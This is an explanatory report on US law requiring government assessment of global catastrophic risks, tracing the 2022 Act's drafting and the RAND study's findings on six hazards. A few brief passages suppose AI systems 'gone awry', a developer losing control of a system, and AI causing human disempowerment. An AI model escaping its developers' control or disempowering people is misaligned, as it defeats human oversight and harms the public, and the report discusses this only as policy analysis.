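# Statutory duties for government assessment of global catastrophic risks

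## What a legal duty to assess catastrophic risk consists of

An assessment duty is a statutory provision that requires a named public body to analyse a risk. It usually comes with a reporting duty, which requires that body to send its findings to a legislature, another authority or the public. Most assessment duties concern familiar dangers such as floods and epidemics, but a few laws cover disasters that could harm civilization as a whole. For example, the United States' Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 (the 2022 Act) requires a single assessment covering nuclear war, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, abrupt climate change and emerging technologies.

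### Global catastrophic risk and existential risk

The 2022 Act, now in Title 6 of the U.S. Code (*Domestic Security*), defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale" and existential risk as the potential for human extinction.

Many scholars use "existential risk" to cover more than extinction. According to Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, common definitions also include disasters of similar magnitude that leave people alive, such as a permanent global collapse or a long-lasting world dictatorship. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term in 2002, had in mind any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys several competing definitions and finds it "not completely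 clear" what the notion amounts to. If a statute covers only extinction, officials don't have to decide which other outcomes would be bad enough to count. Even extinction isn't sharply defined, though. According to Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, some research treats it as having occurred once fewer than 5,000 people remain.

The American definition of global catastrophic risk sets no numerical threshold. In a RAND study for the US Department of Homeland Security, Willis and colleagues compare it with a threshold of more than 10 million deaths or more than $10 trillion in damage, taken from a paper submitted to the United Nations. The influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 meets that threshold. On a literal reading, cancer does too, because it kills about 10 million people every year, but nobody uses the term to mean cancer. The threshold also excludes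 an event that kills relatively few people but brings down governments across the world.

These risks differ from an ordinary national emergency mainly in their reach. When a volcano buries a region in ash, the rest of the country and its neighbours can send help. A supereruption is a global catastrophic risk because it would do the same local damage and also put enough sulphur gas into the atmosphere to disturb the climate worldwide, so the neighbours would be in trouble too. Willis and colleagues estimate that an asteroid about 30 metres across, large enough to devastate a city, arrives roughly once a century, and one of about 300 metres, large enough to devastate a country, once in 100,000 years. An asteroid of about 3,000 metres, expected once in 10 million years, is an existential risk because it could damage the global ecosystem so badly that humans die out, leaving nobody to recover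 or learn from the disaster.

The similar-sounding term "catastrophic incident" has a lower threshold. The 2022 Act defines it as a disaster that causes extraordinary damage "in an area", so a purely national event can qualify.

### Duty, power and policy

In American statutes, the difference between a duty and a power usually depends on one verb. *Kingdomware Techs., Inc. v. United States* (2016) concerned a law under which the Department of Veterans Affairs "shall award" contracts through a competition restricted to veteran-owned small businesses whenever it can expect at least two suitable bids at a fair price. Neighbouring subsections provided that officials "may" use other procedures for smaller contracts. A lower court had held that the department could ignore the rule once it had met its yearly targets for contracts with these businesses. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed.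 It reasoned that "shall" usually connotes a requirement and "may" implies discretion, and that a statute using both words side by side leaves little doubt about the distinction. The provision opened by stating a purpose, but the Court found that this did not alter the command that followed.

A law under which a minister *may* study asteroid impacts creates a power, which the minister can lawfully leave unused, while a law under which the minister *shall* study them creates a duty. Drafters often mix the two by requiring a report but asking for some of its contents only where feasible or appropriate, which leaves the official a good deal of discretion within a mandatory task. Whether anyone can make a reluctant official perform a duty is a separate question. The plaintiff in *Kingdomware* was a business competing for contracts, and a citizen waiting for a risk report has a much less obvious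 grievance.

Whether a duty is legally binding also depends on where it is written. The Congressional Research Service explains in *How Are Reporting Requirements Submitted to Congress?* that reporting requirements in a statute bind federal bodies, while those in a congressional committee's report do not have the force of law. Agencies may still comply with a committee's request because they want to stay on good terms with the people who oversee them.

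A government can start assessing extreme risks as a matter of executive policy, without a statute. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, in *Managing global catastrophic risks*, urges senior officials to do this without waiting for wider changes to public administration. But the next government can drop the policy just as easily, whereas a government that wants to end a statutory duty lawfully must persuade the legislature to repeal or amend it. That protection is stronger in the United States, where the president's party may not control Congress, than in a parliamentary system, where the government normally has the majority it needs to change the law.

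### The parts of an assessment duty

The Congressional Research Service, in *Congressionally Mandated Reports* (2020), analysed the reporting provisions that Congress enacted in 2017 and 2018. Most specified the report's content, the responsible official, the recipient, the deadline and whether the report would recur. Some also dealt with publication. Any law requiring an assessment of catastrophic risk can be checked for the same features. Because the disasters may be centuries away, the period the assessment covers, its method and the consequences of its findings also matter.

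1. Who must assess. The law may name a minister, an agency, a group of departments or a local body. The named official need not do the analysis in person: the Secretary of Homeland Security holds the duty under the 2022 Act, and the department commissioned Willis and colleagues to do much of the work.
2. Which risks. Some laws name one hazard. Others give a list, or a general category with examples. Broad words leave the choice to the assessor, and Willis and colleagues took "emerging technologies" to mean artificial intelligence and synthetic biology.
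3. Over what period. A five-year horizon all but removes supervolcanoes from view. The 2022 Act looks 30 years ahead.
4. How often. A single report goes out of date, while a frequent one can turn into last year's text with new figures. Ten years, the American interval, suits asteroids far better than it suits a technology that changes within months.
5. By what method. The law may demand numerical probabilities, descriptions of scenarios or consultation with outside experts, or it may be silent.
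6. For whom. A report to a full parliament, to a few committees or to a supranational authority will meet very different readers.
7. In public or not. The answer may lie in another statute. The reporting section of the 2022 Act has no publication clause, but under a general law federal agencies must send the reports that Congress requires of them for online publication 30 to 60 days after submission, with limited exceptions, according to the GPO's *Congressionally Mandated Reports*, the Government Publishing Office's guide for agencies.
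8. What follows from the findings. Often nothing does. A law can instead tie the assessment to emergency plans, as the 2022 Act does, or require a formal reply from the government. Congress has sometimes gone further and held back money: under a 2017 appropriations act, the Secretary of State had to submit a spending plan before committing certain funds for Central America.

The eighth part probably matters most to whether an assessment changes anything. It is also the easiest for a legislature to leave out, because a bill that only requires a study does not threaten anyone's budget.

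The duties described so far fall on public bodies. Some AI laws instead require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to assess their own products, much as a drug manufacturer must test a medicine before selling it. The company knows its product better than any ministry does, but it also has a commercial interest in the result. More importantly, it examines only what one product might contribute to a risk. A government assessment has to cover the whole risk from every source, including all companies' products combined and hazards that no company makes. Company reports would therefore be useful material for a national assessment, but even a full set would not amount to one. The 2022 Act places duties only on government. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs recorded in its report on the bill, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management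 Act of 2022* (2022), that it contained no private-sector mandates.

### The case for legislating

The Senate committee argued briefly that catastrophic events are unlikely and hard to foresee, but that their consequences are severe enough that the government should be better prepared. On its own, this reasoning supports preparing for such events, but the argument for a law depends on why governments would otherwise fail to assess the risks.

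A recurring duty to assess catastrophic risk is useful partly because it requires officials to consider a longer period than their own incentives favor. Willis and colleagues put the annual probability of a supereruption at 6.7 in 100,000, which is about 1 in 3,700 over a four-year presidential term and about 1 in 500 over 30 years. A president who ignores the risk will almost certainly face no consequences while in office, but any money spent on it comes out of the current year's budget.

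Public pressure is an unreliable substitute for a legal duty. Willis and colleagues cite psychologist Paul Slovic's work on "psychic numbing", which suggests that people respond less to each further increase in the size of a disaster and may underrate the events that would kill the most people.

Responsibility for these risks is also split among departments. The 2022 Act lists sixteen sets of senior officials whose designees must take part, from the space agency to the Treasury, and each sees only part of the risk. Willis and colleagues name interactions among the hazards as one of four main factors that change the overall risk, but no single department is responsible for studying those interactions. In *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*, an article supporting the bill, the Federation of American Scientists called this the gap that the legislation would fill.

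The same article argues from cost, comparing the more than $16 trillion it claims COVID-19 cost the United States with a White House estimate of $65 billion to help prevent the next pandemic. Spending that money would lower the chance of another such pandemic without removing it, but would pay for itself if it reduced the probability of a comparable loss by about 0.4 percentage points. The figures do not show that a report to Congress would bring about the spending.

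The Congressional Research Service notes that requiring an agency to submit a plan can force it to attend to matters it would otherwise neglect. Reporting requirements can also serve as a compromise between legislators who disagree about giving the executive a new power. A duty to assess may therefore pass because it does not require anyone to act.

### The case against

Congress receives thousands of reports a year, according to the Library of Congress (2024), and the Congressional Research Service found over 3,000 reporting requirements in the laws of a single two-year Congress. It knew of no complete inventory, so it is hard to tell whether agencies have submitted every required report, or done so on time. Some reports omit information the statute required. Many requirements recur with no end date, and Congress has repeatedly struggled to eliminate obsolete ones. Bills described in the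 Congressional Research Service's *Proposed Changes to Statutory Process for Reexamination of Congressional Reporting Requirements* would have agencies attach to a report any recommendation to abolish the requirement for it. A report due once a decade could plausibly go missing with little notice, although this evidence does not measure how many reports legislators read. That is a reason to care about whether the report is published and what action follows from its findings.

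The objection from false precision is more serious, because better drafting only partly answers it. A legislature wants to know how likely each disaster is, but Willis and colleagues explain why they did not centre their assessment on probabilities. The evidence for several of the hazards is very thin: AI is new, supereruptions are rare and long past, and the processes behind extreme climate change are poorly understood. Asking experts does not supply the missing evidence. Published estimates of the chance of a nuclear war this century run from negligible to more than 80 percent, and a minister would learn very little from their average. Ranking hazards by probability would also treat an orbital calculation and a guess about human decisions as the same sort of number. Willis and colleagues instead asked the same questions about each hazard: how it could unfold, how it would affect lives,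 ecosystems, institutions and human capabilities, how good the evidence is, and where someone could intervene.

This is a good argument against requiring a number for every risk, but a weaker one against using numbers at all, since the same study gives usable frequencies for asteroid impacts and supereruptions. A statute can require estimates where the evidence supports them and an explanation where it does not. The drawback is that an assessor who would rather not commit to a figure can easily give an explanation instead.

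Last, a statutory duty limits the executive's freedom by fixing which hazards it must assess, when, and in what form it must report. Staff working to the deadline cannot spend that time on something more urgent. The Federation of American Scientists anticipated the complaint of "unnecessary bureaucracy" and replied only that the stakes are too high to take chances, which does not answer an official who thinks the hours would do more good elsewhere. Some critics add that focusing on possible catastrophes can draw attention away from harms already under way, a worry that Willis and colleagues take seriously for both climate change and AI. The strength of the objection depends on the size of the burden, but the Congressional Budget Office told the Senate committee that it had not estimated the discretionary costs of carrying out the bill that became the 2022 Act. The duty covers only assessment,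 however, so the government remains free to decide that a risk deserves no further money.

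## How the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act was drafted and passed

The 2022 Act began as S. 4488, which Senators Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced on 23 June 2022. The bill went to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, where Peters was chair and Portman was the senior Republican. It became law on 23 December 2022 as part of the annual defense authorization, but with a different official in charge and without several things its sponsors had asked for.

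### From introduction to enactment

The June text gave the President 90 days to set up an interagency committee on global catastrophic risk and a year to send Congress an assessment. A report due 180 days after the assessment would cover the government's continuity plans, which are meant to keep agencies running and preserve lawful authority in a disaster. The President would also have to write a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs and a plan for carrying it out, which the Department of Homeland Security would test in a national exercise.

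When Peters announced the bill, he stressed continuity, arguing in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Peters Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared for Catastrophic Risks* that national security would improve if the country could keep functioning during catastrophic events. Carson and Rogers, two former members of Congress, made a broader case in *Ignoring global catastrophic risk threatens American national security*. They pointed out that health officials prepare for pandemics, NASA tracks asteroids and the State Department works on arms control, but that the government had never assessed all these threats together. They, too, considered the continuity review essential.

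On 28 July, Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 8574 with Dina Titus, a Nevada Democrat. It was the House companion to the bill before the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. The House referred it to the Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure and the Committee on Foreign Affairs. A subcommittee responsible for emergency management received it the next day, but the bill went no further.

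The Senate committee took up S. 4488 on 3 August, along with many other items, including the naming of a post office in Honeoye Falls, New York (Hill Heat, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, Hazard Eligibility and Local Projects Act*, 2022). Portman and Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, offered a substitute amendment, which replaces a bill's whole text. The committee adopted it and approved the bill by voice vote, so there is no record of how each senator voted. Ten of the fourteen members attended.

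Peters and Portman then tried to attach the text to the defense authorization bill. Senator Jack Reed submitted an amendment on their behalf, which the Congressional Record (2022) printed on 11 October. It would have added a package of homeland security and government-management measures to the Senate's version of the bill, beginning with the catastrophic-risk provisions. Other measures covered satellite cybersecurity, security advice for houses of worship and electric vehicles in the federal fleet. The catastrophic-risk text already differed from the version the committee had approved. It named the Secretary of Homeland Security in place of the President and omitted the continuity report.

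The Senate never finished work on its own defense bill. Its pending text, including many amendments, became the basis for negotiations with the House, according to the Foundation for Middle East Peace's guide *The FY23 NDAA Middle East Related Elements*. The negotiators released their compromise on 6 December, using H.R. 7776 as the vehicle. That bill's official title in the Congressional Record's *James M. Inhofe National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023* (2022) still concerned "rivers and harbors". The House debated the bill on 8 December. The Senate passed it a week later, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Annual Defense Bill Includes Numerous Priorities to Secure the Homeland* (2022). It became Public Law 117-263 on 23 December.

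S. 4488 never passed the Senate. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs formally reported it on 13 December, a week after negotiators had released the final defense text. But the committee's printed report describes the August bill, which still included the President's interagency committee and the continuity review. A lawyer using the report to interpret the Act must first check that the relevant clause remained in the final text. ExecutiveGov's *Sen. Rob Portman Details Homeland Security Provisions in FY23 NDAA* also confused the two versions, describing the measure in December as one to establish an interagency committee.

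### Why a must-pass bill was the route

A freestanding bill normally needs floor time in both chambers, and it lapses if it hasn't passed by the end of the two-year Congress, which for S. 4488 was early January 2023. Attaching it to a must-pass bill, one that legislators expect to enact anyway, avoided separate floor action. The National Low Income Housing Coalition's newsletter article *Congress Reaches Compromise on National Defense Authorization Act* (2022) explains that the annual defense bill attracts unrelated measures because its passage is a "virtual certainty". The coalition was following the defense bill because it also carried housing and disaster-recovery provisions.

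The defense bill could still include an unrelated measure only if the Democratic and Republican leaders of the responsible committees in both chambers agreed. Adam Smith, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, explained this condition in the debate printed in the Congressional Record's *James M. Inhofe National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023* (2022). The two Senate leaders had written the catastrophic-risk text themselves, so the sponsors began with half of the agreement they needed. The condition was an obstacle for other measures, and Heritage Foundation's *The Final Version of the FY 2023 National Defense Authorization Act* reports that many provisions unrelated to defense did not survive.

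This route gave the measure very little scrutiny of its own. The House allotted 40 minutes of debate to a bill of nearly 4,000 pages, and Smith's opening speech dealt mainly with military pay, oversight and the COVID-19 vaccine mandate for service members. Members then had to vote on the compromise as a whole, so their votes are almost no evidence of what they thought about catastrophic-risk assessment. Enactment does suggest that none of the relevant committee leaders objected strongly enough to keep the final wording out. Some of the deletions may have been needed to secure their agreement.

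The Congressional Record's *Explanatory Material Statement* (2022) is the official guide to the compromise, and Congress gave it the same standing as the statement that normally accompanies a negotiated bill. Many of its entries record which chamber's provision the negotiators kept and how they amended it, but not why they preferred it.

Legislators had no full estimate of the cost either. In a letter of 9 November, the Congressional Budget Office listed S. 4488 in a summary table with other bills from the committee. It projected no effect on direct spending and a revenue effect of between zero and $500,000 over ten years, but marked spending subject to annual appropriation as "Not estimated". Annual appropriations would largely fund the staff time, research contracts and exercises, so the estimate left out most of the likely cost. The letter also covered the August version of the bill, which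 included more tasks than the enacted one. The enacted provisions don't authorize any specific sum, so Homeland Security has to find the money in its ordinary budget or ask Congress for more.

### What changed between the drafts

The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs reported the bill with the June text struck through and the August substitute after it. The final wording is in the U.S. Code. The table shows the three versions side by side.

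| Feature | Introduced, June 2022 | Reported, with the August substitute | Enacted, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible official | President, with a new interagency committee | President, with a larger committee | Secretary of Homeland Security and FEMA Administrator; no new committee |
| Frequency of assessment | Once | Every ten years | Every ten years |
| Recipient | Congress | Congress | Four specific committees |
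| Director of National Intelligence | On the committee | On the committee | Not on the list |
| Federal Reserve chair | On the committee | On the committee | Not on the list |
| Period for the cumulative estimate | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |
| Period for the forecast of trends | 30 years | 30 years | 10 years |
| Review of early warning | Yes | Yes | No |
| Report on continuity of government | Yes | Yes, with more content | No |
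| Strategy for civilians | Separate document, due in one year | Annex to existing plans, no deadline | Annex to existing plans, no deadline |
| Form of the assessment | Unclassified; classified annex possible | Unclassified; classified annex possible | No clause |
| Public access to the strategy | Yes; restricted annex possible | Yes; restricted annex possible | No clause |
| Limit on the Secretary's authority | No clause | No clause | No new authority except to coordinate and facilitate |

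According to the committee report's brief account of the August changes, the substitute incorporated technical drafting help from agencies, clarified terms, enlarged the interagency committee, changed the reporting and exercise requirements and protected the existing authority of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The report gives few reasons for these changes and does not explain, for example, why a ten-year interval was chosen. It also cannot explain the changes made in October and December, so the motives for those can only be inferred from the wording and the procedure.

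A President can direct every department to contribute to an assessment, but the Secretary of Homeland Security has no such authority over fellow cabinet members. The October amendment would have had the Secretary "conduct" the assessment and consult the other departments. The enacted law requires the Secretary and the FEMA Administrator to "coordinate" it with senior designees from those departments. A separate clause gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate and facilitate the work. The Secretary can therefore ask the Department of Energy for an analysis of nuclear war, or ask a laboratory or technology company for confidential data, but cannot use the Act to compel them to provide it.

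The duty to report is still firm, since the Secretary "shall submit" a detailed assessment and the Act has no exception for a department that declines to help. Naming one secretary may even make it easier to tell who is at fault if no report arrives, because members of a committee drawn from across the government can share the blame. FEMA's larger part in the final text may reflect the interests of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, whose emergency-management subcommittee had received the companion bill. This is a guess from the wording, but it fits the condition Smith described.

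The August substitute made the biggest improvement by requiring a report every ten years, whereas the June text had required only one. The first report was due by 23 December 2023. The final negotiators then narrowed the audience from Congress as a whole to the Senate's homeland security and armed services committees and the House's transportation and armed services committees. That list omits the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, which had also received the companion bill. It also omits the committees responsible for health or science, whose members might have the most use for a chapter on pandemics or new technology.

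Two officials were dropped from the bill as it was revised. The October amendment left out the Director of National Intelligence. This is odd because the Senate committee had relied on a report by the National Intelligence Council, part of the Director's organisation, to explain why the bill was needed. The chair of the Federal Reserve was still included in October but was gone by December. In the same final round, the negotiators removed the financial sector from a list of systems that emergency planners should assume might have failed. One possible explanation is that each extra subject could bring in another committee whose leaders had to consent, though the Treasury stayed in the bill, which counts somewhat against this. The Secretary and the Administrator can still invite either official as another "stakeholder", but they don't have to.

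**Early warning and trends.** All versions up to October required a review of the intelligence collection, warning systems and other programs needed to evaluate particular threats. An assessment that lacks this review can estimate how likely a severe pandemic is without considering whether disease surveillance would detect it in time. The Secretary must still explain what limits the government's ability to assess risk, which might cover some gaps in monitoring. But a government could understand a hazard well and still have no system for detecting it early.

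The assessment must still estimate the total risk over 30 years, which limits what was lost by shortening the forecast. The negotiators shortened only the separate forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly and why, which now covers ten years. This matches the interval between reports, which may be why they chose it. A shorter period suits technologies whose development is hard to predict, but it could leave out a climate danger that grows slowly for a decade and sharply afterwards.

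The deleted report on continuity of government would have considered whether existing plans could maintain essential functions after a global catastrophe, whether the President should revise the orders behind them, and how much money the plans needed. It was dropped at the same stage as the President's role. Continuity policy rests on presidential orders, so the report may have seemed a poor fit for a duty that now belonged to one department.

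Removing the continuity report also weakened the link between analysis and action. That report had to be "based on the assessed" catastrophic and existential risk. The emergency annex that remained involves the same departments as the assessment, but the Act does not require the annex to use the assessment's findings.

The June and August texts required an unclassified assessment, with any secret material in an annex. They also required the strategy for civilians to be public, except for any restricted annex. The October amendment dropped both requirements. It did propose an online portal for reports to Congress, which may have made a special publication rule seem unnecessary. The general publication law only partly replaces the dropped clauses, because it applies to reports that agencies have already written, whereas the earlier texts would have required the government to write an unclassified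 assessment. The emergency annex is even less open to public view, because it supplements executive plans and the Act does not require anyone to send it to Congress.

The earlier drafts defined global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm, set back, or destroy" civilization. The final text omits "destroy", which probably makes little difference, since destroying civilization would also harm it significantly. A more important change is that a "global catastrophic and existential threat" now includes one that could cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure", even if its effects are not worldwide. A long failure of the American power grid could qualify. The department could therefore fill its list of threats with infrastructure emergencies that it already studies, although the assessment must also address risk at the global scale.

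### What the assessment must contain

The U.S. Code sets out nine matters that every report must include:

1. Expert estimates of the cumulative risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences estimated separately.
2. Analyses of the most concerning individual threats, including separate estimates of likelihood and consequences "where reasonably feasible and credible", and the uncertainties.
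3. A comprehensive list of potential threats, even those with a very low likelihood.
4. Technical assessments and explanations for lay readers, covering the character of each risk and the main factors that affect it.
5. An account of what limits the Secretary's ability to assess the risks, and how research, money, programs or legal authority could help.
6. A forecast of whether and why the risk will increase or decrease significantly over ten years, in both words and numbers, with the uncertainties.
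7. Proposals for better assessment by the federal government in future years.
8. Recommendations for legislation to support assessment, "as appropriate".
9. Other matters that the Secretary considers appropriate, in coordination with the FEMA Administrator and on the basis of other departments' input.

The demand for numbers is strictest where it is hardest to meet. An assessor may omit an estimate for an individual threat if no credible one is feasible, but the requirement for a cumulative estimate has no such exception. Suppose that the hazards are independent, with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on over 30 years. The chance that at least one occurs is

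1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

If one hazard has a well-supported probability of 0.2 percent, about the 30-year figure for a supereruption, and credible guesses for another range from 1 to 30 percent, the total ranges from about 1.2 to 30.1 percent. Almost all of that range comes from the less well understood hazard. The simple formula would also be wrong if hazards interact, as when a pandemic raises the chance of war. Experts can judge the total directly, but they would still be relying on unstated views about each hazard. A wide range with an honest explanation would probably satisfy the text, which requires "estimates" and sets no standard of precision.

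None of the first eight matters requires the Secretary to recommend a way of preventing a catastrophe. The proposals and legislative recommendations all concern better assessment. The Secretary may include preventive measures under the ninth but does not have to. A separate section requires recommendations to Congress about readiness, but these concern the response to a catastrophe after it has begun. An assessment could therefore meet every requirement while describing an alarming risk from engineered viruses and asking only for money to study it further.

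The rules on consultation changed in a similar way. Earlier drafts required the assessor to consult experts from universities, private companies and non-governmental organisations. The Act instead requires regular consultation with experts on each of the six groups of hazards it names. The Secretary can no longer skip any group, but could apparently comply by consulting only government experts.

### How artificial intelligence comes within the Act

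The Act's catastrophic-risk provisions cover AI through the definition of threats, which includes "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies". The words "artificial intelligence" do not appear in these provisions or in their June, August or October drafts, so the omission was not a concession during the final negotiations.

The sponsors had AI in mind. When Peters announced the bill, he said one of its purposes was to help counter the abuse of AI. After the August vote, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared for Catastrophic* gave "AI systems gone awry" as an example of an event the government was unprepared for, and Portman spoke of runaway uses of the technology. The committee's printed report mentions AI only in connection with its abuse.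 The statutory phrase covers both intentional threats, such as a criminal using an AI system to design a weapon, and accidental ones, such as a developer losing control of a system.

Because the wording is general, Congress doesn't need to amend it whenever a new technology appears. The wording also leaves the Secretary to decide which technologies deserve detailed analysis, a choice the RAND researchers later had to make. A report that discussed only biotechnology under this heading would be hard to defend, given the requirement for a comprehensive list and the sponsors' public statements. But the list could mention AI in a single line, because the Act requires detailed analysis only of the "most concerning" threats and does not identify them.

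### The emergency annex and its missing deadline

The Act also requires the Secretary to add an annex to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan, which sets out how federal agencies work together in emergencies. The annex must explain how the government would provide food, water, shelter, basic communications, sanitation, health services and public safety after a catastrophic incident. It must also cover cooperation with states, tribal governments, charities and foreign allies, and ways to help people manage without government relief.

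Congress specified the scenario in unusual detail. The U.S. Code requires planners to assume that several levels of critical infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments are largely inoperable or equally affected, and that the armed forces can't give significant help at home, perhaps because they are fighting a war. Planners therefore can't rely on the usual plan, in which undamaged regions and the military support the affected area. These assumptions also make the annex useful for several very different disasters, because a household without water needs much the same help after a nuclear attack as after an asteroid impact.

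The June bill gave the President one year to finish the strategy, 90 more days to issue an implementation plan and another year before the national exercise. It also required most or all of the organisations involved, including state governments and infrastructure owners, to take part in the exercise. The August substitute turned the strategy into an annex and dropped the deadline, the implementation plan and the list of participants. The committee's report mentions changes to the exercise requirements but does not explain why the annex has no deadline.

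The enacted law still sets no deadline for writing the annex. FEMA must lead an exercise within one year of the annex being added to the plans, and the Secretary must send Congress a report within one year of the exercise, so neither deadline can expire until the department has written the annex.

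## What the US government has produced under the 2022 Act

The Secretary of Homeland Security had to send Congress the first report under the 2022 Act by 23 December 2023. The main document produced under that duty so far is the RAND study by Willis and colleagues, published about ten months after the deadline. RAND's newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (31 October 2024) presented it as a new RAND report. The study covers all six kinds of hazard named in the Act but does not give the estimate of total risk over 30 years that the Act requires.

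### Whether the RAND study is the official report

RAND did the work through the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, a research centre that it runs for the department under contract. The department's science directorate and FEMA requested it. Willis and colleagues describe this as a request for help in conducting the assessment that the Act requires. They write that their analyses will be useful in "informing FEMA's response" to the Act, which implies that the government would write its own response. According to a notice at the front, the results do not necessarily reflect the department's opinion or policy.

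Under the Act, the Secretary must submit a report to four congressional committees, and a contractor can't do that by publishing a study. The Secretary could adopt RAND's text by sending it to the committees, but until then the study is best understood as material for the statutory report. Some readers took it for the official report. The political scientist Pielke (2024) wrote in *Global Existential Risks* that the Department of Homeland Security had published its first assessment two weeks earlier.

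It is unclear whether the Secretary sent the committees this study, a different report or nothing. A formal submission should appear in the Government Publishing Office's online collection of mandated reports, unless an exception to the publication law applied. Officials could have sent Congress a draft or a separate document before RAND published the study, so the publication date doesn't prove that the department was late. If the committees first received the assessment when the public did, the department missed its deadline by about ten months.

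Submitting the study unchanged would also leave gaps. Its introduction lists the tasks under the Act that the researchers undertook, which do not include the cumulative estimate, the comprehensive list of threats or the recommendations for legislation. Omitting the recommendations may be lawful, since the Act requires them only "as appropriate". The missing list is harder to excuse. Willis and colleagues write that the Act "narrowly identified" six threats, but the U.S. Code gives the six as examples and requires a list that includes even very unlikely threats. The study uses severe solar storms to illustrate how governments can manage a risk, suggesting measures such as stockpiling high-voltage transformers, but it never assesses the storms themselves. A storm that disabled power grids for months would seem to fit the Act's definition of a threat.

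It is also unclear how much the other departments named in the Act took part. Willis and colleagues thank officials from Homeland Security, FEMA and the health department by name, along with many unnamed people. NASA or the Department of Energy may have contributed through a separate process, but the study does not describe one.

### How the researchers worked

The study is mainly a review of published research. On 11 September 2023 the researchers searched several databases for peer-reviewed articles in English published since January 2013, combining the names of the hazards with terms for risk assessment and global catastrophe. Six teams, one for each hazard, then reviewed the results. They used only unclassified, nonsensitive material, so any secret intelligence about nuclear forces or biological weapons would have to come from elsewhere in the government.

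The delay is unsurprising, because the searches took place about 15 weeks before the statutory deadline. In that time the teams would have had to read the literature, write six assessments and respond to peer review, and the department would have had to consult its partners and send the result to Congress.

The teams measured deaths within a few years of the event in broad bands, from millions or fewer up to billions. They used severity, geographic extent and duration to judge damage to ecosystems, disruption of economies and governments, and loss of human capabilities.

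They also graded their confidence in each link between a hazard and its ultimate effects. They have high confidence that humanity can recover from a noncatastrophic event and that extinction would be permanent, neither of which is very informative. Based on past disasters, they have medium confidence in their understanding of how people recover from a catastrophe. They have low confidence in the other links, including how a catastrophe might lead to the collapse of civilization and whether survivors could rebuild. Low confidence means that the current understanding could easily change, not that the outcome is unlikely. The Act requires an assessment of both catastrophic and existential risk, and the difference between them depends largely on these poorly understood links.

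### Findings on the six hazards

Willis and colleagues conclude that global catastrophic risk has been rising and will probably keep rising over the next decade. The table summarises their findings.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Most serious consequences | Trend over ten years | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervolcanoes | About one supereruption in 15,000 years | Hundreds of millions to billions of deaths | Constant | Clear that supereruptions occur; global effects uncertain |
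| Asteroids and comets | One impact in about 10 million years for an object 3,000 metres across | Possible human extinction | Constant or falling | Geological record and observations of the sky |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century from negligible to over 80 percent | Hundreds of millions of direct deaths and billions of indirect ones | Rising | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones |
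| Climate change | Less than 1 percent for warming above 4°C | Deaths, damage to ecosystems, slower economic growth | Rising | Good for near-term temperatures, poor for tipping points |
| Severe pandemics | No single figure | Mass illness and death, economic and social disruption | Rising | Strong for natural outbreaks, thin for accidents and engineered pathogens |
| Artificial intelligence | Deeply uncertain | Worsening of other risks, unstable institutions, human disempowerment | Rising, by an unknown amount | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

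**Supervolcanoes.** A supereruption releases at least about 1,000 cubic kilometres of material. Fast flows of hot rock and gas would destroy everything within roughly 100 kilometres. An eruption in the central United States might also eliminate 95 percent of the country's soybean and corn production for several seasons. The country grows 28 percent of the world's soybeans and 32 percent of its corn. The local effects could kill tens of thousands to tens of millions of people, depending on the volcano's location.

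The larger danger is global cooling. Sulphur dioxide in the upper atmosphere turns into droplets that reflect sunlight, which could lower average temperatures by about 1 to 2°C and change regional temperatures by as much as 4°C. Harvests would fail, and Willis and colleagues estimate that between hundreds of millions and billions of people would die as a result. They have low confidence in this range because most of the available figures are rough rules of thumb or speculation, such as a scientist's remark on a news website. Estimates of how often supereruptions occur are much better supported.

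The risk from asteroids and comets may fall over the next decade because astronomers are getting better at finding dangerous objects and governments are working on ways to deflect them. NASA had tested only one deflection method when the study appeared. No comparable defence exists against supervolcanoes, as proposals to drain heat from a magma chamber or release magma gradually are still untested.

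**Nuclear war.** The study isn't quite consistent about whether a nuclear war could cause human extinction. Its summary table says severe ecological damage could do so, but the nuclear chapter concludes that a war with existing or foreseeable arsenals is unlikely to. The study adds that states could conceivably build weapons and stockpiles capable of causing extinction. Together, the passages suggest that present arsenals threaten a global catastrophe and that extinction would probably require a very different arsenal.

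Pielke highlighted the conclusion that climate change threatens regions severely but is unlikely to cause a worldwide catastrophe. In a passage he quotes, the researchers consider a threshold of 25 percent of the population dead, or about 2 billion people. They found no published study suggesting that climate change could kill that many people in a single event, and they judged that even the deaths accumulated over a century would not reach the threshold.

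This is good evidence against the strongest claims about mass death. It is weaker evidence about the 2022 Act, which covers anything that would significantly set back civilization worldwide and does not require a quarter of humanity to die. Elsewhere the researchers discuss a threshold of 10 million deaths, which is 200 times lower. They also write that warming above 4°C could be catastrophic, and their summary doesn't say what period its probability of less than 1 percent covers. Pielke is right that the study does not class climate change as an existential risk, but it could still be a global catastrophic risk, which is a lesser category.

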